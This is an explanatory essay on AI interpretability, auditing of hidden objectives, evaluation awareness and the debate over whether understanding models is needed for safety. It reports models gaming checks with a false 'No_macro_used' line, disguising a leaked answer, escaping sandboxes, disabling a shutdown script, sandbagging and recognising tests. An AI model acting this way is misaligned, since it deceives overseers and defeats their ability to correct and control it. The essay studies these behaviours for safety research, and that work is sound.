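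In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) explain that if the conjecture is true, rare behaviour probably leaves a detectable structure inside a network. If it is false, circuits that nobody can explain may be common, and we should expect to find them in AI models. ARC writes that a refutation might lead it to change direction. Dunbar and Aaronson worked out which wide random networks behave enough like random functions to replace the circuits in the conjecture, but they did not settle whether it is true.

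Cryptographic methods can disguise a model so thoroughly that nobody can tell from its weights how it works, even though an explanation may exist. ARC therefore wants to build the explanation alongside the network, by following each step of training. It thinks this might cost about as much as the training itself, and considers doubling the cost a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

### From random networks to trained ones

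By the end of 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had methods that competed with sampling on several mathematical problems with random components. One was to estimate the chance that a random point on a sphere lies on the chosen side of each plane in a randomly chosen set. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes how similar methods apply to random logic puzzles.

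The first full result for neural networks came in May 2026. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied untrained networks made only of MLP layers with random weights. Their algorithm starts with a statistical description of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, without running any input through the network. The description includes the average of each activation, how pairs of activations vary together, and, in versions that use more compute, similar measures for groups of three or four.

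The best versions of the method were roughly 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling for networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, or about 330,000 weights, and about 1,000 times as efficient for networks with two hidden layers. The researchers also proved that, for networks of any fixed depth with a certain class of neurons, their method is more efficient than sampling once the layers are wide enough.

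The results for rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues gave their algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 test runs. That many runs would usually miss an event with a probability of around one in 570,000, but the algorithm estimated such probabilities with a typical error of under 30%. It still beat the alternatives for events almost 100 times rarer.

The advantage shrinks as networks get deeper. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. In 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a site that hosts programming competitions, offered $100,000 in prizes for better methods, again on random networks.

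Trained networks are a bigger obstacle, because training gives the weights a structure that the algorithm ignores. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a tiny network to imitate another, the training worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. *AlgZoo* is the Alignment Research Center's collection of very small trained models. The center would consider it a "major research breakthrough" to match sampling on most of the larger ones, including one with 432 weights.

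This algorithm also does not cover transformers, the architecture leading models use, and no simple formula describes the ordinary text these models take as input. ARC tested other methods on transformers with one to four layers. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, the methods that used the model's internals did better than plain sampling.

ARC's main idea for trained networks, described in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, is that an explanation would record the structure in the weights in compressed form, and an algorithm would treat the rest as random. Any such method needs the weights, so it could not warn developers before training began. But it could be used during training to make a model avoid a rare disaster that had never come up in its examples. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director, who returned that year to spend six months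 mainly on this research, calls it "an ambitious bet".

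## Has looking inside models made them safer so far?

The Alignment Research Center's methods do not yet work on commercial models, but other tools do. Anthropic has examined its commercial models before release using sparse autoencoders, steering and written descriptions of activations. Such a tool makes a model safer when it reveals a problem that someone then fixes, and it is worth the effort only if an easier method would have missed the problem. Researchers have shown several times that these tools can reveal problems. It is harder to find cases where a developer fixed something as a result, or where easier methods would have failed.

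### The first auditing game

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment they called an auditing game. They trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to find out what it was. The model had learned from invented documents about errors in reward models, the systems that score answers during reinforcement learning. Its objective was to do whatever it expected those systems to score highly. One supposed error was giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it did not belong.

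Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and did not find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and wrote prompts designed to draw the objective out.

The game showed that people can find a hidden objective without knowing what to look for, but not how much interpretability helped, because the losing team lacked the training data as well as the weights. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds text by meaning rather than exact words, had also worked well on the training data. He concluded that the task needed interpretability less than he had thought.

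### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

That same month, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a more discouraging result. They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. A detector that uses only a few sparse autoencoder features should be less able than an ordinary probe to learn accidental patterns in its training examples, so it should work better on jailbreaks that were not in those examples.

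*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* reported that ordinary probes were nearly perfect, while detectors built on sparse autoencoder features did worse on new kinds of jailbreak. The team concluded that simple probes worked very well and took little compute, and it gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on many datasets. Sparse autoencoders sometimes did better on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. Simpler methods also achieved similar results at spotting poor-quality data and misleading correlations, two uses for which sparse autoencoders had seemed promising.

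Marks disputed what DeepMind's experiment showed. He argued that even an autoencoder that separated a model's activations perfectly into concepts might not produce a better detector, so the failure is weak evidence of how well autoencoders separate concepts. He also does not count a probe as interpretability if people use it only to sort inputs and learn nothing from the direction it finds. In his view, the result suggests that interpretability in general was less useful for this task, which is a broader criticism than DeepMind's.

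Nanda, who was on the DeepMind team, replied that this was only one of many results that had changed his mind. Several other practical uses had failed, and the few successes seemed narrow or contrived. He wrote that if sparse autoencoders were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find uses for them. He still thought they were good for suggesting explanations that nobody had considered.

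Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unexpected problems. He hopes for more from cases where developers know what they are worried about but cannot collect examples that isolate it. For instance, a model may give the answer it believes or the answer it expects the user to believe. These answers are the same when the user is right, and it can be hard to gather enough cases where they differ. Another commenter doubts that this problem would arise in practice if developers put as much effort into collecting examples as into interpretability.

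The harmful-intent probes are still a practical success for looking inside models. They use activations that an outsider cannot see, and they take little compute. But a probe needs a known target, so it would not have helped the teams in the auditing game.

### Black-box and white-box audits

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the human teams in *AuditBench* with an AI agent that could start afresh each time. They trained versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

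The researchers trained four models for each behaviour, 56 in total. Two of the four learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from invented documents that described it. Within each pair, they used a weaker method to train one model not to confess and a stronger method to train the other.

The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

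| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and many prepared openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat and many samples of the model writing the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and many samples of the model continuing plain text | 58.0% |

The three best tools are black-box methods, which do not examine the model's activations. They work by taking the model out of its usual role. When one of them made a model write the user's side of a conversation, the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. None of the white-box tools, which read or change activations, helped with that behaviour.

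White-box tools helped on the easiest group of models, those that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered it by three to four percentage points. Steering towards honesty hurt performance because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false admissions.

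In one case, a sparse autoencoder clearly led the agent to the answer. A model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in eight with the autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two of the black-box tools.

In another case, a model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent didn't use this evidence. It kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour.

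The comparison slightly favours the black-box tools. Each of the three best black-box tools used a second AI model to write varied prompts, and without that help the same techniques did no better than chat. Sheshadri and colleagues filtered the output of the white-box tools but did not give them a comparable assistant. They expect such help to matter less as agents improve. They also did not test natural language autoencoders, which have helped agents investigate a different misaligned model.

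Black-box methods have failed too. In 2025, Jordan Taylor and colleagues ran a game with models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify those models. A model that hides an ability can do nothing, which gives an outside auditor little to investigate.

### Internal checks before release

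Real models are a different test, because nobody knows in advance what is wrong with them. When Anthropic releases a model, it publishes a system card, a report on how it tested the model and what it found. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described trying sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and similar methods as practical tools for its assessment. It went further two months later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview.

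During Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic monitored sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. It regularly sampled records of the model's work and flagged any in which one of these features was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. Claude sorted the flagged records into groups and discarded those where the model had only been reading or writing fiction about the concept. People then read the most worrying groups.

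In one flagged record, the model had to delete some files, but a bug in the training task had left it without a tool for deleting them. It emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing became active as it considered doing so. The workaround was harmless, but rewarding it might have taught the model to ignore restrictions it represents as moral, and emergent misalignment shows that such lessons can spread widely.

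Anthropic writes that it sometimes corrected training problems that this monitoring revealed. This is the most direct evidence that looking inside a model has made it safer. Anthropic also kept the readings out of the training signal, as Amodei had recommended for his scan. But it does not report how many problems it corrected, how much the corrections changed the model, or how many of the problems a careful reader of the same records would have found.

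Reading what the model wrote would have been enough to expose some of the worst cases. In one case, an early version of the model accidentally saw the answer to a task after being told not to read it. It submitted the answer and widened the margin of error so that the result would not look suspicious. Features for manipulation and for avoiding suspicion were active then, but the model had also written that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

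In another case, the internal evidence added more. A user had told the model not to use macros (small programs that automate steps in other software). The model used them anyway and put a line at the top of its code that set the variable "No_macro_used" to true. A reader could see that the line was false but might have taken it for a careless mistake. A second model, trained to translate activations into words, described the line as a trick to mislead an automated checker. Anthropic did not test whether the internal state behind that description caused the first model to write the line.

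Developers want to prevent such behaviour as well as notice it, but changing the strength of a feature can have unexpected effects. When the model was searching for passwords it wasn't authorised to use, weakening a feature for unsafe code made it return to ordinary methods. Strengthening the same feature also reduced the searching, because the model began to refuse the task. In other settings, a moderate increase made misbehaviour more likely, while a larger one made it less likely. Steering towards relaxed emotional states made destructive actions more common, although calm had reduced cheating in Sonnet 4.5.

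None of this decided whether Anthropic released Mythos Preview. The company limited the model to selected partners because of its hacking skills, which had shown up in ordinary tests.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

Internal checks have probably been most useful for judging the tests used on models, since good behaviour in a test means less if the model recognised the test. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 openly showed that it recognised a test about 13% of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. This figure excludes cases where the model recognised a test but didn't mention it.

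Anthropic tried to count those cases too for Mythos Preview. The researchers took conversations from an automated audit, in which another AI model puts Mythos Preview through invented situations, and removed any where the scenario itself mentioned testing or monitoring. They had a separate model describe in words Mythos Preview's activations at the start of each reply. A grader then checked the descriptions for signs that Mythos Preview took the situation for a test.

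It found no sign of awareness, spoken or unspoken, in 83.0% of the replies. Another 7.6% showed awareness, mostly unspoken, and the remaining 9.4% were ambiguous. The rate of awareness is therefore between about 8% and 17%, depending on how many of the ambiguous replies involved it.

These percentages are for single replies, but a model that recognises a test once can behave differently for the rest of the conversation. Of the conversations, 28.7% contained at least some unspoken awareness. As a control, the researchers examined about 2,700 replies from real programming work inside Anthropic and found unspoken awareness in seven, or roughly 0.3%. The method therefore does not flag replies indiscriminately, though Anthropic notes that the rate might be higher in real situations with higher stakes.

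The measurement is less certain than its reported precision implies. Anthropic also trained a probe for evaluation awareness, and its readings correlated only weakly with the written descriptions. Four published examples come from replies that both methods flagged. In one, a fictional bank customer gave subtle signs of being suicidal. The model responded gently, offered crisis lines and wrote nothing that treated the customer as fictional, but the description of its activations mentioned an AI safety test.

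To find out whether awareness of being tested was improving the model's behaviour, the researchers suppressed it in an early version by subtracting three directions from the activations. These represented being tested, being monitored, and acting differently when observed. Misbehaviour increased moderately, and most of the increase came from helping users with harmful requests. Deception rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with this awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than the unmodified Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

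Anthropic had seen a similar pattern in Opus 4.6, and thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes two interpretations of it. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or suspicion may be part of how it recognises people trying to misuse it, in which case it would be just as suspicious of them in real use. Thezvi thinks it should not be very hard to test which is right. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suspected a fairly innocent explanation, that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles, but could not rule out that this made the model look more honest than it was.

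The concern has grown with later models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after the Mythos Preview card. When it suppressed the model's test awareness, deception rose more than it had in any earlier model. In June, Anthropic described Mythos 5's awareness of tests and grading as significant and said the model did not always put it into words. Its analysis of the model's internals also suggested that Mythos 5 represents some reckless actions as wrong while taking them.

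Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, came out in September and reports spoken awareness in line with earlier models. Its analysis of internals gives examples of unspoken awareness but no rate, so it doesn't show whether the 8–17% has gone up or down.

Some of those examples suggest that recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. In several records, an early version of Mythos 5.1 seemed to register that a situation was fake and offered an opening for an unauthorised action, and it took the action anyway. In another, it claimed that one of its strategies for a game had won "in my runs". The claim had to be false, because the model had no means of running anything. The description of its activations said that it was inventing the experiment, which helped to show that the claim was not an honest mistake.

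Anthropic mostly applied these checks to records that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged. A Claude model carried out the investigation and sorted the findings before people reviewed them. This could matter because Mythos 5.1 grades bad behaviour slightly more leniently, by about 0.1 points out of 10, when told that the culprit was Claude.

Anthropic concluded that the patterns were not a sign of serious misalignment. In the same card, it raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because of the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity tests, such as the three break-ins by Claude models.

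By November, the models seemed much safer on one of the behaviours behind those incidents. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

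Yet Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, also said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement in the sandbox could come from the models recognising the test. The published percentages don't show whether it does, but repeating the scenarios with test awareness suppressed would help answer that.

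### How much a clean audit is worth

Take 1,000 models, again with a hidden aim in one of every ten, and an audit that finds 75 of these 100 and never accuses a harmless model. Then 925 models pass, and 25 of them have a hidden aim. A clean audit lowers the chance from 10% to 2.7%. If the audit finds only 25 of the 100, then 975 pass, 75 of them with a hidden aim, and the chance is still 7.7%. In general, if p is the chance before the audit and d is the share of hidden aims that it detects, the chance after a clean result is

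p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

AuditBench gives some idea of d for planted behaviours. The best tool found 58.0% of them, which would lower the chance from 10% to 4.5%. The hardest group of models had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Tools found an average of 22.2% of the behaviours in that group, which would lower the chance from 10% to 8.0%.

Real audits also produce false alarms, which AuditBench cannot measure because all of its models have something to find. If the audit that detects 75% also wrongly flagged one harmless model in ten, the chance that a model with a clean result has a hidden aim would rise only to 3.0%. But fewer than half of the models that failed the audit (75 out of 165) would really have a hidden aim. A company under pressure to release a model could then easily dismiss a bad result.

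An internal audit can be worth doing even if it is no better than behavioural testing. If each method finds half of the hidden aims and their failures are unrelated, together they find 75%, and the chance that a model passing both has a hidden aim falls to 2.7%. If they miss exactly the same models, the second audit adds nothing and the chance stays at 5.3%. The case for looking inside therefore depends on whether it finds what other methods miss. The sandbagging game suggests that black-box methods miss some things, but in AuditBench black-box methods found the opposition to regulation and the favouritism towards Anthropic more reliably than a sparse autoencoder did.

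Nobody knows the value of d for aims that nobody planted. To measure it, researchers would need a collection of models whose hidden aims arose on their own, and a way to identify those aims without relying on the audit. Researchers can count the misses in AuditBench because they know what they planted, but in Mythos Preview, Anthropic could count only what it found.

Planted aims may be unusually easy to detect. Researchers normally add them in a short, narrow round of extra training, which Julian Minder and colleagues showed in 2025 leaves readable traces in a model's activations. An aim that developed gradually, alongside everything else a model learned, might be spread more widely and leave no such trace. Researchers can also only plant aims they think of. On the other hand, researchers train these models not to confess, whereas a model with an aim of its own might be as open about it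 as many of the Hugging Face agents were about acting unethically.

Even among planted behaviours, d depends heavily on how the model acquired them. In AuditBench, changing only the training cut the same agent's average success rate on the same 14 behaviours from 51.3% to 22.2%. A more capable model with a reason to hide its behaviour could be even harder to audit.

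## Is understanding AI cognition necessary for managing catastrophic risk?

An audit that misses many hidden aims is most worrying if developers have nothing else to rely on. They can also cut a model off from the internet, read what it writes, restrict what it may do, or decide not to build it. Some researchers think that such measures could keep the risk of catastrophe low even if nobody ever worked out how models think. Others think this is hopeless. The two groups often talk past each other, because "we need to understand AI" can mean any of four things:

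- Understanding is necessary. Without it, nobody can build very powerful AI at an acceptable risk.
- Understanding is sufficient. With it, the risk would be acceptable whatever else people did.
- Understanding is useful. It lowers the risk by some amount.
- Understanding is the best use of effort. The next researcher or the next million dollars would lower the risk more here than anywhere else.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. The probes that detect harmful requests show that looking inside a model is useful, but not that it is necessary. Understanding AI cognition can also be necessary and still be a poor investment. If a full theory of AI cognition would take 50 years and superintelligence were five years away, even generous funding would not produce the theory in time. The sensible response would be to delay superintelligence, which is roughly what Soares and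 Yudkowsky recommend.

### The case that it is necessary

Engineering usually matures by trial and error. Early submarines often crashed, flooded or exploded, and engineers learned from these failures how to build better ones. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They think humanity would not survive a similar failure of a superintelligence, so its builders would have to know what they were doing beforehand.

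*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from the same supplement, guesses that interpretability is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 as far along as it would need to be for researchers to understand AIs as well as Deep Blue's builders understood Deep Blue. Those builders could have said exactly what every number in the program meant. Outsiders have sometimes believed that researchers were much further ahead. In 2023, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of opaque AI reasoning. Nanda publicly called this false, and a partner at the firm who had made the same claim to the Senate later admitted that it was untrue.

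One of the best results Yudkowsky had seen by the end of 2024 shows how limited the understanding of AI cognition still was. Many models at the time answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, looked at which parts of a small Llama model became most active on this question. Some were related to the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 as a date or a verse. When the researchers suppressed the parts for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded the work but noted that the same bug would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program.

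The main reply is that developers can plan to survive a misaligned model instead of having to rule one out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sets out two lines of defence. The first is to train the model to be aligned. The second, which researchers call AI control, uses monitoring and access control to limit the harm the model can do if the training fails. AI control depends on what the model is unable to do, whatever its goals. Similarly, a bank doesn't need to understand its cashiers' motives if no single cashier can open the vault.

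A bank vault is safe from its cashiers because they are no cleverer than the people who designed it. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the same would be true of a superintelligence and its guards, and the record of containing much weaker systems is mixed. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

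Whether understanding is necessary therefore depends on how capable the system is. People have used the models that companies have released so far without understanding them, and no catastrophe has followed, so understanding has not been necessary yet. But nobody has shown that any other method would prevent a catastrophe with a system that can outwit everyone guarding it. Most of the practical disagreement is about systems between these two levels of capability, and how long it will take to get from one level to the other.

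### Would full understanding be enough?

Few people claim that understanding would be sufficient. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, comes close in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. He imagines that researchers who had solved interpretability could turn down the parts of a model that produce cheating and deception, and monitor the model in use with something like a near-perfect brain scan. He writes that this would solve many of the hardest problems in AI safety, or bring them much closer to a solution.

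Yudkowsky and Soares are less hopeful, even though they once urged a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on the field. In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, they ask what researchers would do after detecting a dangerous thought in a model. Training the model until the detector stopped flagging it might only teach it to avoid detection, as with Amodei's scan. Researchers could use another AI to monitor the model, but a weak one would probably miss things that brilliant human scientists miss, and one capable enough might be dangerous itself.

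Understanding a model also doesn't stop people from misusing it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried* describes how a malicious employee could take a well-behaved model, remove its safety filters and direct it to carry out a huge cyberattack. This could happen even if the company knew exactly how the model worked.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that an agent far more capable than people might remain unpredictable even if they knew its mechanism, so ignorance of the mechanism is not the fundamental problem. Deep Blue's builders, for example, knew what every number in it meant, but they could not work out its next move in their heads, because doing so would have required them to play chess as well as it did.

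*The Limited Upside of Interpretability* extends this point to agents acting in the world. It argues that the most efficient way to predict what a complex agent will do in an environment is generally to run it there. But this method doesn't help in deciding whether to run the agent there at all.

But Deep Blue's builders could predict with great confidence that it would try to win, make only legal moves, and never do anything except play chess. Such predictions about a system's aims and limits matter more for safety than predictions of its individual moves. *The Limited Upside of Interpretability* accepts that simplified, large-scale models of an agent have a realistic chance of making some reliable predictions about new situations.

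Deep Blue's aim was easy to know because a programmer had written it down. A trained model's aims are somewhere in its weights, and researchers cannot yet read them directly.

### One layer among several

*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) argues that interpretability tools, like behavioural tests, make errors, and that researchers who search a model for deception and find nothing cannot easily show that they didn't miss it. Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards, since a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear, while faking its internal processing seems much harder. He now argues that this reasoning holds behavioural testing to a stricter standard than interpretability.

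Nanda suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability. He does not expect any existing method to meet that standard against a superintelligence, so he wants to combine several. If three safeguards each missed 10% of dangerous cases and their failures were unrelated, only 0.1% of cases would get past all three. But if all three failed for the same reason in 2% of cases, perhaps because the model had detected that it was being tested, about 2.05% would get through, roughly 20 times as many. Nanda thinks interpretability could help because it may fail for different reasons from other safeguards.

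Commenters on Nanda's post debated whether nearly complete understanding would change this. One suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the remaining 0.1%, where any deception might be. Another replied that existing explanations account for more like 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers have tried to explain. A third worried that the 99.9% would include a very long list of rules of thumb that are each sensible alone but might combine into something nobody expected.

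A commenter who works on AI control added that evidence from inside a model may not persuade anyone besides the researchers who found it. A politician can easily understand a transcript of a model stealing a password, but would have to trust the people who interpreted a direction in the model's activations. That could keep interpretability from settling arguments about how dangerous AI is, which Amodei hopes it will do.

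Nanda and Soares agree that today's tools would not make superintelligence safe. Nanda sees three options: people could decline to build it, rely on earlier AI systems to discover better safety methods, or deploy it without reliable safeguards and "roll the dice". He gives more weight than Soares does to those earlier systems, which he expects to be much easier to test and control, and for which imperfect tools could be well worth having.

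His team at Google DeepMind turned this view into a research programme in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team gave up on completely reverse-engineering networks. It now starts with a problem that matters for safety, picks a measurable proxy task, and tries the simplest methods first.

The team's leading example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness, the model's rate of misalignment on existing tests rose from 0% to about 8%. They understood only a small part of the model, but that was enough to show that the 0% result was misleading.

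The simplest way to explain a model's behaviour sometimes doesn't require examining its internals. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve maths problems, but a script would shut it down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the script, even after researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. The DeepMind team read its chain of thought and guessed that it was confused about which instruction came first. After they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied.

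One commenter on the programme objected that nobody can plan major discoveries this way, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have explained how their theories would change the world before they had them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* likewise describes ambitious interpretability as a slow bet whose benefits nobody can specify in advance, and calls the pragmatic alternative "quietly broken". The DeepMind team concedes that the objection might be right and wants part of the field to keep doing basic science. But it thinks researchers already find such work so appealing that the next person to join the field should probably do something more practical.

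Another commenter defended the practical approach by arguing that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. That is a good argument for working on existing models, but it doesn't answer Soares's question about what a system will do in a situation no one has observed. The team can choose test tasks that resemble that situation, but it has to run them on today's models.

### Complex systems and simple explanations

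In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability is probably attempting the impossible. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing every molecule in the air. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person could keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, a billion times less. If so short a description captured what the model does, they argue, the model would not have needed to be so large. A short explanation must therefore leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

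This argument is strong against a short explanation of everything a model does, but weaker against short explanations of particular behaviours. Nine values describe much of how GPT-J, a model with about six billion weights, represents a number when it adds. A tendency to deceive may be much more complicated than arithmetic, though, and nobody has yet described one so compactly.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite results from the field that held up poorly under further testing. One method highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network, but its pictures barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of sentences. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the neurons that the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla used for one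 task, but their account worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

In May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns on all this research "roughly nonexistent", which now looks too harsh. They dismissed sparse autoencoders, for instance, which Anthropic later used to find and correct problems while training Mythos Preview.

They would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. One of their reasons is that a model often keeps most of its behaviour when researchers remove an entire layer, which suggests that its overall organisation matters more than any single part. They report using the approach to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. Anthropic used a similar technique when it subtracted a direction from Sonnet 4.5.

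So they object only to starting from the smallest parts, not to looking inside models. But their argument about unusual cases also applies to their own method. A single direction for honesty is an even shorter description than a circuit diagram, so it presumably leaves out more.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made a broader objection in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). Nanda had listed 20 ways in which interpretability might make AI safer, and Segerie disagreed with most of them. He argued that other methods could probably do better at whatever people want to use interpretability for, especially catching deceptive models. The success of black-box tools in AuditBench supports his argument, as does the Gemini experiment. Sonnet 4.5 is a harder case for his argument, because there the behavioural tests themselves had gone wrong.

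Segerie could reply that better behavioural tests would have fixed the problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes one attempt at such a test. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue them from the same point. But when the task involves tools, another model has to simulate the tools' responses, and small inconsistencies can reveal that the situation is artificial.

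The same post reports a surprising result that favours behavioural testing. Models that often reasoned about how they were being assessed respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what people usually fear. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so a test can evidently still help to compare models that recognise it. The result provides little evidence about a model that would misbehave only after gaining far more power.

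### Where the next million dollars should go

These objections matter most for how to spend money and time. Hendrycks and Hiscott want to scale mechanistic interpretability down, while Yudkowsky and Soares would still spend the billion dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that in early 2025, interpretability had about 0.1% as many people and 0.01% as much funding as work on making AI more capable. If so, its funding could grow tenfold and still be only a thousandth of what companies spend on capabilities. Any shortage of money for safety research comes much more from the small total than from interpretability's share of it.

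Skilled researchers are harder to find than money, so the choice between kinds of safety research still matters. Nanda would probably start by monitoring the chain of thought, which he considers an easier win than interpretability. He also told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had become "a big convert to probes", a simple and boring technique that works. Probes look inside the model but require almost none of the deep understanding that Soares wants. Someone could therefore support gathering evidence from inside models without supporting work on a theory of cognition, or the reverse.

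Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said in October 2024 that he did not think people would ever interpret what happens inside neural networks, for fundamental reasons, though they might get some interesting clues, according to a Spanish-language report in Xataka. He would rather change how AI systems reason, and hoped that the process by which an AI reaches its answers could break down into parts that people can interpret.

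A mathematical proof shows why this might work. A reader can check each line without knowing how the mathematician thought of it. If an AI's decisions came in the same form, people could rely on the steps without understanding the network that produced them. But few important decisions can be checked this way. A plan for running a power grid depends on judgements about weather, equipment and people that no one can verify line by line. The steps would also have to be the ones that determine the answer, which is not always true of the chains of thought that models write today.

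### If the danger is not real

Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), rejects the premise behind most of this debate, that AI might wipe out humanity. He considers it a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. He argues that technology companies have spent years promoting a myth of very clever men who create things ordinary people can't understand, and that they now seem to believe it themselves. Ball thinks journalists should have examined where the warnings of Coxon and Hubinger came from, and that arguing about whether the probability is 10% already concedes too much.

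Ball is right that building AI does not make someone an authority on human extinction. Developers admit that they don't understand their own models, which is a reason to doubt their confident predictions, whether hopeful or frightening. But the industry did not invent the fear. Ball notes that people have voiced it for years and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a well-known book about it in 2014. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the risk, and Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the companies' most important project. Even if the industry does benefit from the fear, that is weak evidence that the fear is unfounded.

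If Ball is right about extinction, understanding AI cognition is not necessary to prevent it, but would still be useful. Amodei writes that companies keep AI out of some financial and safety-critical work because nobody can set firm limits on its behaviour. He also suggests that the ability to look inside models might let people block all jailbreaks systematically, instead of discovering them one at a time.

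### Steam engines, aspirin and survivable failures

People have often used things successfully before they understood them. Dean Ball gives the example of steam engines. In 1712, Thomas Newcomen built one to pump water out of a mine, 112 years before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines. Medicine has many similar cases. Bayer started selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane didn't show how it works until 1971.

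Both histories include disasters. In 1865, boilers exploded on the American steamboat *Sultana* and more than 1,000 people died. Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in the 1950s, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. But each disaster left many people alive to investigate it, and governments responded to such failures with boiler inspections and stricter drug trials. Inspections, stronger materials and better valves did more than thermodynamics to make boilers safer, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to manage AI without a complete theory.

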